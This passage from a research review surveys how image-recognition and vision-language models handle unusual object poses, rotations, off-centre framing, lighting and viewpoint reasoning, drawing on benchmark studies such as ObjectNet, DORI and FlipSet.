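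Strict checking by eye seems to remove unusual pictures. The most direct of three tests of this idea used ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set with three versions. In these versions, an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of workers had agreed that a picture showed its category. The version with the least agreement had the most varied pictures and most resembled LAIONet, while the version with the most agreement most resembled ImageNet.

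The second test used the original captions of about a third of ImageNet's pictures. Some captions matched their picture's category poorly and matched many other categories better, so the text alone is unlikely to explain why those pictures were chosen. For the third test, Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the pictures whose text was most similar to ImageNet's captions. These pictures were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of categories. This is weaker evidence than the first test provides, because the source of the pictures also changed, from Flickr to the wider web.

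The comparison measures variety in general, and CLIP's features also respond to background and style, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from viewpoint. LAION's makers also selected partly by picture, using CLIP to drop pairs whose picture and text matched poorly. Searching captions also can't find views that nobody photographed.

Still, how pictures are collected clearly affects how stereotyped they are, and it leaves traces in much larger collections too. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a network to tell which of three big collections a picture came from. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they replaced the pictures with maps showing only how far away each point was, a network was still right 73% of the time. This would be impossible if all three collections were fair samples of the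 same visual world. The collections differ in subject matter as well as viewpoint, since one has many outdoor scenes and another has many digital graphics.

### Light, exposure and age

Large image collections are uneven in camera settings and lighting as well as viewpoint. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined the camera settings recorded in 13 collections totaling over a billion images. The settings cluster at a few values, such as shutter speeds of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 of a second. Cameras chose the settings automatically for 50 to 80% of the pictures, and most pictures come from well-lit places. But only 3.3% of the images had all the settings on record, and these come disproportionately from sites such as Flickr and Wikipedia.

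Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed everyday objects in their usual poses at over 700 combinations of camera settings, under bright and dim light. The image classifiers they tested did best on well-exposed pictures and worse on dark or washed-out ones. As with accidental views, part of this drop comes from lost information, because a very dark photograph shows less of the object. The models also had trouble with phones, which is a clearer case of skewed data. Most of ImageNet's pictures date from before 2009, and only CLIP-type models without further training on ImageNet recognised modern phones.

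### What captions leave unsaid

Many image models learn from captions, so they also depend on what people mention. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for four things that people tend to leave out because they seem obvious or irrelevant: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. For example, someone might caption a picture "a cat and a dog" without saying that the cat is on the left.

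An estimated 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, describe a spatial relation and 1.7% a count, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The estimates come from a keyword search, with samples checked by hand to see whether the words described something visible.

More data of the same kind did little to help. The researchers tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with training sets ranging from 80 million to two billion pairs. On a four-way test of "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", where random guessing would score 25%, the smallest model they list scored 31% and the four larger ones scored between 26% and 28%. Only counting improved much with scale. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that people leave out the same things in many languages.

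Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When annotators described 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

Whether the rarity of such captions causes the models' failures is less certain. In a collection of two billion, 0.1% is still about two million captions, so a lack of examples is not the problem. Their share of the collection may matter more than their number, perhaps because rare cases contribute little to the average error that training reduces. Other researchers blame CLIP's training task, because a model can often match a picture to its caption without knowing which object is on the left.

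A small experiment by Kamath and colleagues supports the explanation based on shares. They trained the model LLaVA-1.5 further on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Counting made up about 7% of one set and 39% of the other. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the first set and from 49.8% to 54.4% with the second.

Several 2024 models whose makers had not fully disclosed their training data scored above 90% on the spatial test. Scale therefore does not prevent models from learning these relations, but it is unclear whether those models learned them from ordinary captions or from data collected for the purpose.

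The study did not count words for viewpoint, but people probably have just as little reason to write "a kettle seen from the front". If so, a model trained on captioned images gets more images of some views than others, and few of the captions name the view.

### What a model could have learned

A count of views shows only what was available to learn from. A network might learn to recognise sideways kettles from just a few pictures, or by applying what it learned from sideways jugs. Training programs also often crop pictures at random, which changes the proportions of different views. The counts come from public collections, but the companies behind many of the strongest models do not publish their training data.

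## Image recognition models tested on controlled viewpoints

A graphics program can render the same object from any angle, including angles that are hard to photograph. Researchers use these images to test what networks have learned from training data that shows some views more often than others, because they can rotate the object without changing anything else.

### From strange poses to ObjectNet

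Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, on realistic computer models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain grey background. When an object stood upright and turned as if on a turntable, the network named it correctly in 83% of pictures, compared with 77% for ImageNet's photographs. They then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances. For the typical object, the network was right only 3% of the time.

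Viewpoint explains only part of this fall in accuracy. Many of the random pictures showed the object far away and therefore small, and the network's correct answers came disproportionately from pictures in which the object was close. Small rotations are better evidence of the effect of angle, and turning an object by as little as eight to ten degrees could change a correct label into a wrong one. The network made far fewer errors on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

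The network recognized objects better from typical views, but its wrong answers varied widely, with no clear default. It gave the 30 objects 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels between them. Even counting only errors to which it assigned a probability of at least 70%, it gave the typical object 240 different wrong labels.

Two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, also failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. Most of this overlap could be chance, because networks that each get about 97% of poses wrong would share about 97% of their errors even if they failed independently.

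For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about how to turn the object, what background to put it against and where to hold the camera. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on these shared kinds than they did on ImageNet. The drop combines the effects of rotation, background and viewpoint, so it does not show how much each contributes. ObjectNet has no training pictures, and its terms forbid adjusting a model on the test pictures.

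By 2025, large models had closed this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports scores for three sizes of an image model from Meta, measured by the number of adjustable values in the part that processes images. The model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures.

| Size | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared kinds | ObjectNet, all 313 kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
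| 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The first two columns of scores are not strictly comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories that a model can confuse, while the part of ObjectNet that shares categories with ImageNet has only 113. But this difference is the same for every model size, and the smallest model scores 6.5 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet while the largest scores 2.8 points higher. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest model's ObjectNet score by 1.1 points and its ImageNet score by only 0.2. ObjectNet scores might have risen more because videos often show an object from changing angles, although these videos also had unusually detailed captions.

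A model does not seem to need captions to learn visual features that work well on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns its features from pictures alone and is matched to text afterwards. It scored 80.5% on ObjectNet, compared with 84.4% for SigLIP 2, a model of similar size that learns from captions throughout.

The workers who took ObjectNet's photographs could only use objects they had at home, in positions they could arrange. A high score on ObjectNet therefore does not show that a model would recognise an overturned fire engine.

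### Turning objects two degrees at a time

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, built on the method of Alcorn and colleagues but kept each object's size fixed while changing its angle. They used 3D models of 17 objects, including a tank, a rocking chair and a mountain bike. Starting from upright, they turned each object through a full circle in two-degree steps, in each of three rotations. For a truck, they replaced the turntable rotation, which produces only ordinary views, with one of the other rotations from a different starting position. They rendered every pose against two photographs of suitable places and against plain grey.

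Of the resulting 27,540 pictures, Abbas and Deny used the 1,683 within ten degrees of upright as the comparison and counted the rest as unusual. They chose only objects that ResNet-50 named correctly in more than 90% of the near-upright pictures, so few of the failures could be due to poor drawing or a difficult category.

All 38 networks did worse on unusual poses. The average drop was 29.5 percentage points, and the largest was 45.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained partly on 300 million automatically labelled pictures, had the smallest drop, at 14.5 points.

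The type of network, the training task and the use of captions made little difference. Larger training sets helped most, but only when the network was also large. A smaller version of the best network, with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, was trained on the same 300 million images and did no better than many networks trained on far fewer.

Training on more pictures did not guarantee better results either. SWAG learned from 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, 12 times as many as Noisy Student, but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training program randomly rotated and slanted its pictures, while SWAG's only cropped and mirrored them. They did not retrain either network to test whether this difference explains the result, and across all the networks they compared, such alterations did not reliably help. CLIP also did worse than the size of its training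 set would suggest, perhaps because it had no further training on ImageNet's categories. Giving it descriptions such as "an upside-down forklift" to choose from helped only slightly.

Abbas and Deny also rotated the objects within the picture plane, like the hand of a clock, which hides no part of them. Most networks did only slightly better than when the objects were rotated in depth, so most of their advantage on canonical poses must come from what they learned or how they were built rather than from hidden surfaces.

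The best networks recognised objects rotated in the image plane better than objects rotated in depth, so the surfaces hidden by rotation in depth may account for more of their remaining errors. Noisy Student was especially accurate when the whole image was rotated, background included, as in its training. It was less reliable when only the object was rotated.

When objects were turned in depth, every network did worst at about 90 degrees and improved somewhat as the object approached upside down. This may be because a quarter turn can leave only the roof or underside of a truck facing the camera, while an upside-down truck can still show its whole side.

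Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a tilted object, which suggests that they were partly recognising the place. But the best networks did better when the background tilted too, and better still on the main test when there was no background.

Abbas and Deny then combined changes by turning objects about all three axes and also making them smaller. Compared with the usual presentation, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points, and the best network was right 75% of the time. A simple rule predicted the results well for most networks:

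*p*(correct when turned and small) ≈ *p*(correct when turned) × *p*(correct when small).

For example, a network that correctly identifies 80% of rotated objects and 90% of small ones should identify about 72% of objects that are both. If the rule holds for further changes, such as poor light or a partly hidden object, a network could handle each one fairly well and still fail often when several occur together. Testing one change at a time would then underestimate how often a network fails outside the laboratory.

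Tests on real photographs gave a milder result. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects, and compared them with ordinary photographs of the same ten categories from ImageNetV2. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on the video frames on average, but four networks trained on very large collections lost almost nothing. However, walking around a chair does not show it from below or upside down. These networks seem to have learned the views that people can easily get, and still have more trouble with other views.

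### People and networks on the same pictures

Some of the networks' errors seemed like ones no person would make, such as mistaking a tank standing on its end for a shield. Others were excusable, such as misidentifying a hammerhead shark whose head was hidden. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test to find out how many of the errors were excusable, and reported it in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

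One study used 3D computer models of 51 objects, each drawn at 180 random angles. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 labelled these images. For each object, the test set included the upright view, one turned view that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and one that it had labelled wrongly. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the set had 147 images instead of 153. Each question offered two names, the right one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had favoured, so guessing would score 50%.

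Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering coloured noise then appeared for half a second to stop them from processing the picture further. Nobody saw the same object in two poses. Afterwards they repeated the test with no time limit and took two seconds per picture on average.

| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
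| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People who had a couple of seconds to look had no trouble with the turned objects, so the pictures must have contained enough information to identify them. After only a brief glimpse, people nearly always recognized upright objects but recognized turned ones less reliably. Unlike people, the five vision networks cannot spend longer on a hard picture.

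The choice of pictures was biased against networks. EfficientNet had failed on 45 of the 96 turned pictures (47%), but Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. To check the effect of this bias, they looked separately at the turned pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People scored nearly 100% on these, while the five networks averaged 80.0% and SWAG scored 82%. The gap is smaller but still large, even though these pictures if anything favour networks, since one network had already labelled them correctly. On the pictures EfficientNet had got wrong, the five networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. Weighting the two groups to match EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses gives the five networks an average of about 76%, which is probably fairer than 67.1%.

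When Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only ten degrees, the five networks scored between 91% and 100%, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the networks' errors at larger rotations either.

### Equal scores and different mistakes

People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds scored about the same on turned objects as the five networks did. It would be tempting to conclude that these networks work like a person's first glance. But two viewers with equal scores may find different pictures difficult, as Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) stress in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*

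Researchers check this with a measure called error consistency. Suppose viewers *i* and *j* are right on shares *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ of the pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ).

If *c*ₒᵦₛ is the share on which this really happens, then error consistency is

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ).

Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures by chance. κ is 0 if they agree at that rate, 0.5 if they agree on 79% of pictures, and 1 if they always agree.

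The five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors. For example, all five mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. People had more trouble than the networks telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which have similar outlines. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry rely on an object's overall structure and networks on its details. They base this on looking through the pictures and have not yet tested it by changing structure and surface separately.

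Half the turned pictures were chosen because they had fooled one network, which probably made the other networks' errors look more alike. But Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, found the same pattern without selecting pictures this way. They showed 15 people pictures of objects from 16 categories, turned in depth, for 200 milliseconds each. The networks' errors were highly consistent with one another, people's errors were moderately consistent, and the consistency between people and networks was low.

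In the same study, people and networks became less accurate at similar angles, especially when viewing objects from above or below, although people did better throughout. Geometry may therefore largely determine which angles are hard, while training and design affect which objects a viewer gets wrong at those angles and how often.

Al-Tahan and colleagues also found that the type of network accounted for little of the difference between models, while the number of training pictures accounted for about 15% and the training task for about 20%. Abbas and Deny, however, found that the training task hardly mattered. The two studies tested different sets of networks, and models that share a training task often share other features, so neither study settles how much the training task matters.

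### What Gemini's score does to the general claim

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a point of people with unlimited time. If that score is genuine, this one exception refutes the claim that networks trained on ordinary large collections must fail on unusual poses. Gemini's two versions also did almost equally well on the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet and on the others, with differences of 4.7 and 2.7 points, compared with 26 points for the five vision networks.

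Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible explanations for Gemini's performance. Unlike the vision networks, Gemini received the two names and could have compared each with the picture. It may also have trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of turned objects. Or it may have trained on pictures of these particular objects, because the computer models were available online. It would still have had to recognise them at random angles, but this is easier with familiar objects. Google has not published enough about Gemini's training data to decide between these explanations. The names alone cannot explain the result, because Claude 3 Opus also received them and did no better than guessing.

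The two-choice format may also have raised Gemini's score. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that multiple-choice tests inflate multimodal models' scores when the wrong options are too easy to reject. Here, the wrong options for turned objects were names that EfficientNet had either chosen by mistake, such as "toaster" for a canoe, or ranked close behind the right one. A similar network might choose these wrong names, but a model that processes the picture differently might not. People had the same options, so comparing them with Gemini is still fair, but neither score measures how often people or Gemini could have named the object without being given options.

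No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. Models released within about a year of one another scored from 45.8% to 97.7%, so it would be unwise to use those scores to predict how their successors would do.

### Which views upset every model

Naming tests show that a view is hard, but not why. The comparison of nine image models by Michalkiewicz and colleagues offers a way to separate geometry from training without naming anything. Its instability score for a view *v* is

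ins(*v*) = (1/|*N*|) Σ *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*)),

where *f*(*v*) is the model's list of features for the picture taken from *v*, the sum runs over the set *N* of neighbouring views *u*, and *d* measures how far apart two lists are. For each model, the researchers counted the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable.

They then used a program to sort each model's unstable views into two groups with similar features. They treated the tighter group as accidental views, because objects that appear as only a line or a flat patch should look alike. They treated the looser group as unfamiliar views. The overlap between two models, mentioned earlier as 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unfamiliar ones, is the number of views in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one. If two models each flagged 100 views of each kind, they would share about 68 accidental views and about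 21 unfamiliar ones.

This is roughly the pattern to expect if accidental views depend on geometry and unfamiliar ones on each model's training data. But the nine models also differed in design and training task, either of which could make their results differ on unfamiliar views. The overlap of 0.12 is still well above chance, since two random sets that each held 3% of the views would overlap by less than 0.02, so some views may be rare in nearly all the models' training data.

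The third overlap, 0.99 for stable views, is much less informative than it looks. Every model had 97% of its views labelled stable, so even two models with no unstable view in common would score about 0.94.

The label "unfamiliar" is the weakest part of the argument because nobody counted how often these views occurred in the training data. The looser group contains whatever did not fit in the tighter one, including blurred frames from real videos. Such a mixed group would overlap less between models even if training data had no effect. The sorting matched a person's judgement of which views were accidental only 78% of the time on average. The match rose to 90% when the researchers counted all unstable views as accidental, which suggests that many of the supposedly unfamiliar views were accidental too.

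Geometry also limits a model less than CLIP's 3% accuracy on accidental views suggests. In another test, the researchers trained one extra layer on top of each model, using household objects seen from all around, and tested it on new objects. The nine models averaged 94% accuracy on stable views, 80% on unfamiliar ones and 71% on accidental ones. CLIP reached 63% on accidental views. The extra layer cannot recover a surface hidden from the camera, but it can learn that a thin vertical line in this collection is probably wall art. Some errors that seem to be caused by geometry are therefore due to too little training on uninformative views.

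These results also help explain the mistakes the networks shared in Ollikka's test. If hidden surfaces had caused those errors, people who saw the pictures only briefly should have failed on the same ones, and mostly they did not. All five networks received their final training on the same ImageNet categories, whereas the nine models came from more varied sources. Both findings would be consistent with the idea that networks trained on similar pictures struggle with similar views.

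### Objects away from the centre

Framing can be tested in the same controlled way as viewpoint, but without the problem of hidden surfaces, because an object can move sideways in a picture and still look the same. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs of a small object, such as a pot, placed on, under or to one side of a chair or table. The models chose between four descriptions of each picture: the small object, the furniture, both, or something else in a description of similar length. The right answer was always "both", and guessing would score 25%.

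Every model did worse when the small object was away from the centre. The original CLIP was affected least, though its larger version still fell from 94.2% to 76.7%. A version of EVA02, a more recent relative of CLIP, fell from 89.5% to 33.5%. Neither higher resolution nor training meant to improve attention to detail reliably helped. Several models scored well below 25% on the off-centre pictures, the score expected from guessing, so they were not just guessing. In one example, CLIP changed its answer from "a pot and a chair" to "a chair" when the pot was moved away from the middle.

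An object under a table may also be smaller or darker than one on top of it. To rule out these differences as the cause, Chew and colleagues pasted small pictures of single objects onto textured backgrounds, either in the middle or near the edge, without changing the pictures' size. The two models whose results they plot were still less accurate near the edge.

CLIP seems to lose information about off-centre objects late in its processing. It divides a picture into small squares, computes features for each, and combines them into one summary, which it then compares with the text. In the examples that Chew's group examined, features for squares outside the middle still reflected the off-centre object, but the summary drew mostly on the middle and omitted it. CLIP could reasonably have learned to favour the middle from web photographs, where the object named in the caption is usually near the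 centre, but the study did not vary the training data to test this.

Some of the loss can be reversed without retraining. When the researchers used another program to find the objects and draw red boxes around them, EVA02's off-centre score rose from 33.5% to 73.5%, but the score of the smaller original CLIP fell from 31.9% to 21.8%.

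## Vision-language models tested on rotation and change of viewpoint

Vision-language models such as GPT-6 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, unlike CLIP, write their own answers to questions about one or more pictures. Some tests require them to name an object in an odd pose. Ollikka and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 could do this about as well as people. Other tests require them to reason about the viewpoint, for example by working out how far a kettle has turned or what someone across the table can see. Models that are good at naming objects can be very bad at reasoning about viewpoint.

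### From picture to answer

Vision-language models typically have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP or a similar model, computes features for each region of the image. A connecting layer converts these features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes an answer.

A wrong answer can therefore come from the encoder, which may fail to record which way the kettle faces, or from the language model, which may not use what the encoder recorded. Fixing the encoder might require training on pictures from more angles, while fixing the language model might require training on more questions whose answers depend on the angle.

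Orientation affects how well models answer even everyday questions about pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the pictures in a general test in 49 ways and measured how much accuracy nine models lost. Flipping the pictures upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of 42 severe corruptions, which included noise, fog and heavy compression. They infer that the models have strong expectations about which way up pictures should be. However, a flip also mirrors any writing and swaps above and below, while the expected answers stayed the same, so part of the loss may come from the questions rather than from those expectations.

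### Recognising a place from another side

In *4MT-VLM*, Markus Frey adapted a clinical test of spatial memory. The model gets a picture of a computer-generated landscape and must find the same place among four options, where guessing would score 25%. All four options share one camera direction, and their light and weather differ from the first picture, so matching colours and shadows does not help. In 20 of the 100 trials, the camera direction stays the same as in the first picture, which shows whether the model can recognise the place at all. In the other 80, the camera moves 45 to 180 degrees around the landscape.

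Frey tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, then repeated the test with wrong options that differed more from the right one.

| Size of Qwen2.5-VL | Studied view | Rotated view | Rotated view, easier options |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 30% | 29% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 55% | 31% | 27% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 18% | 26% |
| 72 billion | 75% | 20% | 28% |

The larger models were much better at recognising the place from the studied view, but no better once the camera moved. With 80 trials, guessing would usually score between about 15% and 35%, so the apparent decline on rotated views could easily be chance. The human scores given earlier, 100% and 82%, came from a single participant, so they show that the trials can be solved but not how well people usually do.

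Across all 16 models, accuracy was 61% with no rotation, 32% at 45 degrees, 21% at 90, 15% at 135 and 23% at 180. The 15% score is worse than guessing, so something drew the models to wrong options. Frey suggests that they compare the options with something like a mirror image of the studied picture, which partly works for a half turn but misleads at angles in between. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dip at intermediate angles for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini when they had to describe a scene from another figure's position. A half turn simply swaps left with right and near with far, but there is no such shortcut for 135 degrees.

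OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every place from the studied view but only 31% of the rotated ones. Frey also tested it on new landscapes with one, two, four or six landmarks, and its accuracy on rotated views rose from 15% with one landmark to 75% with six. We can't conclude that extra landmarks caused the rise, because the wrong options also became easier to rule out. Frey measures the difference between two places *i* and *j* as

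*D*(*i*, *j*) = min over φ of (1/*K*) Σ ‖*R*(φ)*p*ᵢₖ − *p*ⱼₖ‖,

where *K* is the number of landmarks, *p*ᵢₖ is the position of landmark *k* in place *i*, and *R*(φ) turns the whole place by an angle φ. In other words, lay one map on the other, turn it until the landmarks fit as well as possible, and average the distances that remain. With only one landmark, a turn can always bring the two maps into the same direction, and all that is left is a difference in distance from the centre. The typical wrong option was 0.9 metres away from the right one by this measure with one landmark, and 28.6 metres with six.

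In another experiment, Frey kept the same four-landmark places and camera angles and changed only the wrong options, so that the typical distance between the correct answer and the nearest wrong one rose from 6.8 to 31.4 metres. Luna's accuracy on rotated views rose from 31% to 55%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 39% to 85%. The open models in this comparison did not improve significantly. Luna and Gemini evidently retain some information about a layout when the camera moves, but it is too imprecise to distinguish similar places.

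### Noticing a turn and measuring it

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler case than landscapes, which contain several things to keep track of. It used two photographs of one product on a turntable. The photographs were taken every five degrees, so the researchers knew the exact angle between any two. They tested nine open models and three from OpenAI, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, and gave five people a sample of the same questions.

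| Question | Guessing | Open models, average | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 33.3% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 39.2% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles was it? | 11.1% | 19.6% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 25.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

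A model could have gotten the high scores in the first row without recognizing rotation. The two pictures were identical when the object had not turned, so the model only had to check whether they differed.

When asked for the exact angle, the three open models that the researchers examined closely chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92% to more than 99% of their answers, although those angles were correct for only a third of the pairs. They answered "90°" 67% to 75% of the time, and that answer was right about 13% of the time, hardly more often than a random choice would be. People's mistakes were usually close to the correct angle, such as 45 degrees instead of 30.

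When the researchers removed the pictures and left only the question, at least 97.5% of the answers were still 0, 90 or 180 degrees. This default must come largely from the language model. Right angles and half turns are probably much more common in text than turns of 135 degrees, so better-balanced photographs might not remove the default.

*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tests orientation more broadly. Its test, DORI, has 33,656 questions about 67 kinds of object, some coarse (is the car facing the camera?) and some precise (at what angle?). The best of 24 models scored 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the precise ones. On a smaller set with only three options per question, experts scored up to 92% and beat the best commercial model by roughly 20 points.

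In one DORI task, models must judge whether an object is in its canonical orientation, or usual pose, and if not, what would restore it. On the coarse version, most of the open models scored below the 35% expected from guessing, and Qwen3-32B scored 7%. Scores that low suggest the models kept making the same mistake. For instance, they may have overused "Cannot be determined", which was an option in every question.

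After further training on about 27,000 DORI examples, a small Qwen model gained 37 to 43 points on DORI questions not used in that training, and up to 27 points on other tests of spatial reasoning. Its design evidently allowed it to learn much more about orientation than it had learned from its original training.

### What the encoder keeps

Several researchers had blamed the encoder for these failures, since an encoder trained on captions that rarely mention the angle might discard it. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested this on four open models. They rotated pictures, or objects pasted into them, by one degree at a time like the hand of a clock, and recorded the encoder's output at each step. They then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that estimates the angle from a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers.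 (It predicts the angle's sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees counts as close to 1 degree.)

The researchers fitted the probe on 80% of the angles for each set of pictures and tested it on the rest. Its average error was below three degrees for every set. Yet when asked directly how far a picture of a dog was rotated, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" for 149 of 180 angles and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 142.

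The language model receives information about the picture only through the encoder. For these pictures, a formula could recover the angle from the encoder's output, so the encoder had preserved it, and at least part of the failure occurs in later processing.

But the probe's task was easier than the language model's. The probe was fitted separately to each set of pictures, including the same picture at neighbouring angles, whereas the language model needs a rule that works for new pictures. The probe's estimates also became nearly random when the background was rotated too. An encoder might record orientation differently for every picture, which would make orientation easy to decode for one dog but hard to use in general. The information is also spread across many of the encoder's roughly 3.4 million numbers. Gopinath's group had to replace at least 540,000 of them to change the probe's estimate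 of the angle for LLaVA-OneVision. They think this spread could make the angle harder to use, but they do not commit to a cause.

The turntable study by Wang and colleagues included a stricter check, because it tested probes on objects they had not been fitted to. It also used turns in depth rather than within the picture plane. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100:

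score = 100 × (*a* − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

where *a* is accuracy averaged over the possible answers and *q* is the accuracy expected from guessing. From the encoder's numbers, probes scored about 98 on whether an object had turned, but only 28 to 30 on whether the turn was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 on the exact angle. So the encoders seem to record the size of a turn in depth poorly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can't read.

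The language models used only part of the information available to them. A probe reading a model's internal state just before the answer was 17 to 19 points more accurate at judging whether a turn was small, medium or large than the model itself was from the same state. The researchers also trained a small decoder to estimate the size of the turn from the encoder's numbers, and gave the model that estimate in words. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the small, medium or large question rose from 40.7% to 66.7%, and its average over all eight tasks in the study rose from 46.8% to 58.0%. When the hint gave the correct rough size, based on the true angle, the average was 65.3%, still below the human average of 81.8%.

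### Answers that repeat the input

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested models' ability to read rotated text separately from their ability to predict the result of a rotation. They made 342 short strings from characters that turn into other readable characters when upside down, as a 6 turns into a 9. Each model read a picture of the original string, then a picture of the rotated string. Finally, it saw only the original and had to predict the string that a half turn would produce.

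Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings correctly in both kinds of picture but predicted only 0.3% of the rotated ones. MiniCPM-V-4.5, the best of the nine models at prediction, read about 96% and predicted 6.1%. The reading scores show that the models could recognise the right answer when shown it, though not that they can read upside-down writing, since every rotated string also looks like an ordinary upright one.

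The gap remained when the researchers replaced the pictures with typed text, so the image encoder can't be the whole explanation. They also examined the internal states of one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B. While it was predicting, its state partly resembled its state when reading the rotated picture, but its last layers favoured the original string. Unlike "90°", this default changes with the input, because it is the string the model has just been given.

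People sometimes describe a scene from their own viewpoint instead of someone else's. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make a similar mistake, using a benchmark called FlipSet. Each picture shows a card with a few characters, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The model must choose what the monkey sees from four options: the string after a half turn ("18"), the string as the camera sees it ("81"), a wrong string that resembles the right answer, and an unrelated string.

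Across 103 models, 75.9% of all answers repeated the camera's view and only 9.0% were correct. (The paper's abstract describes the 75.9% as a share of errors, but the full breakdown shows it is a share of all answers, or 83% of errors.) Mistakes this concentrated suggest that the models default to the camera's view and don't just have trouble turning the characters. GPT-4o-mini shows a similar pattern in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. Its accuracy fell from 82% when the other viewpoint was close to the camera's to 7% when it was opposite.

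FlipSet's question may itself be confusing. A card lying flat on a table appears rotated by a half turn to someone on the opposite side. But the paper describes the card as upright with the monkey facing its back, so one might expect the monkey to see a blank sheet or mirror writing.

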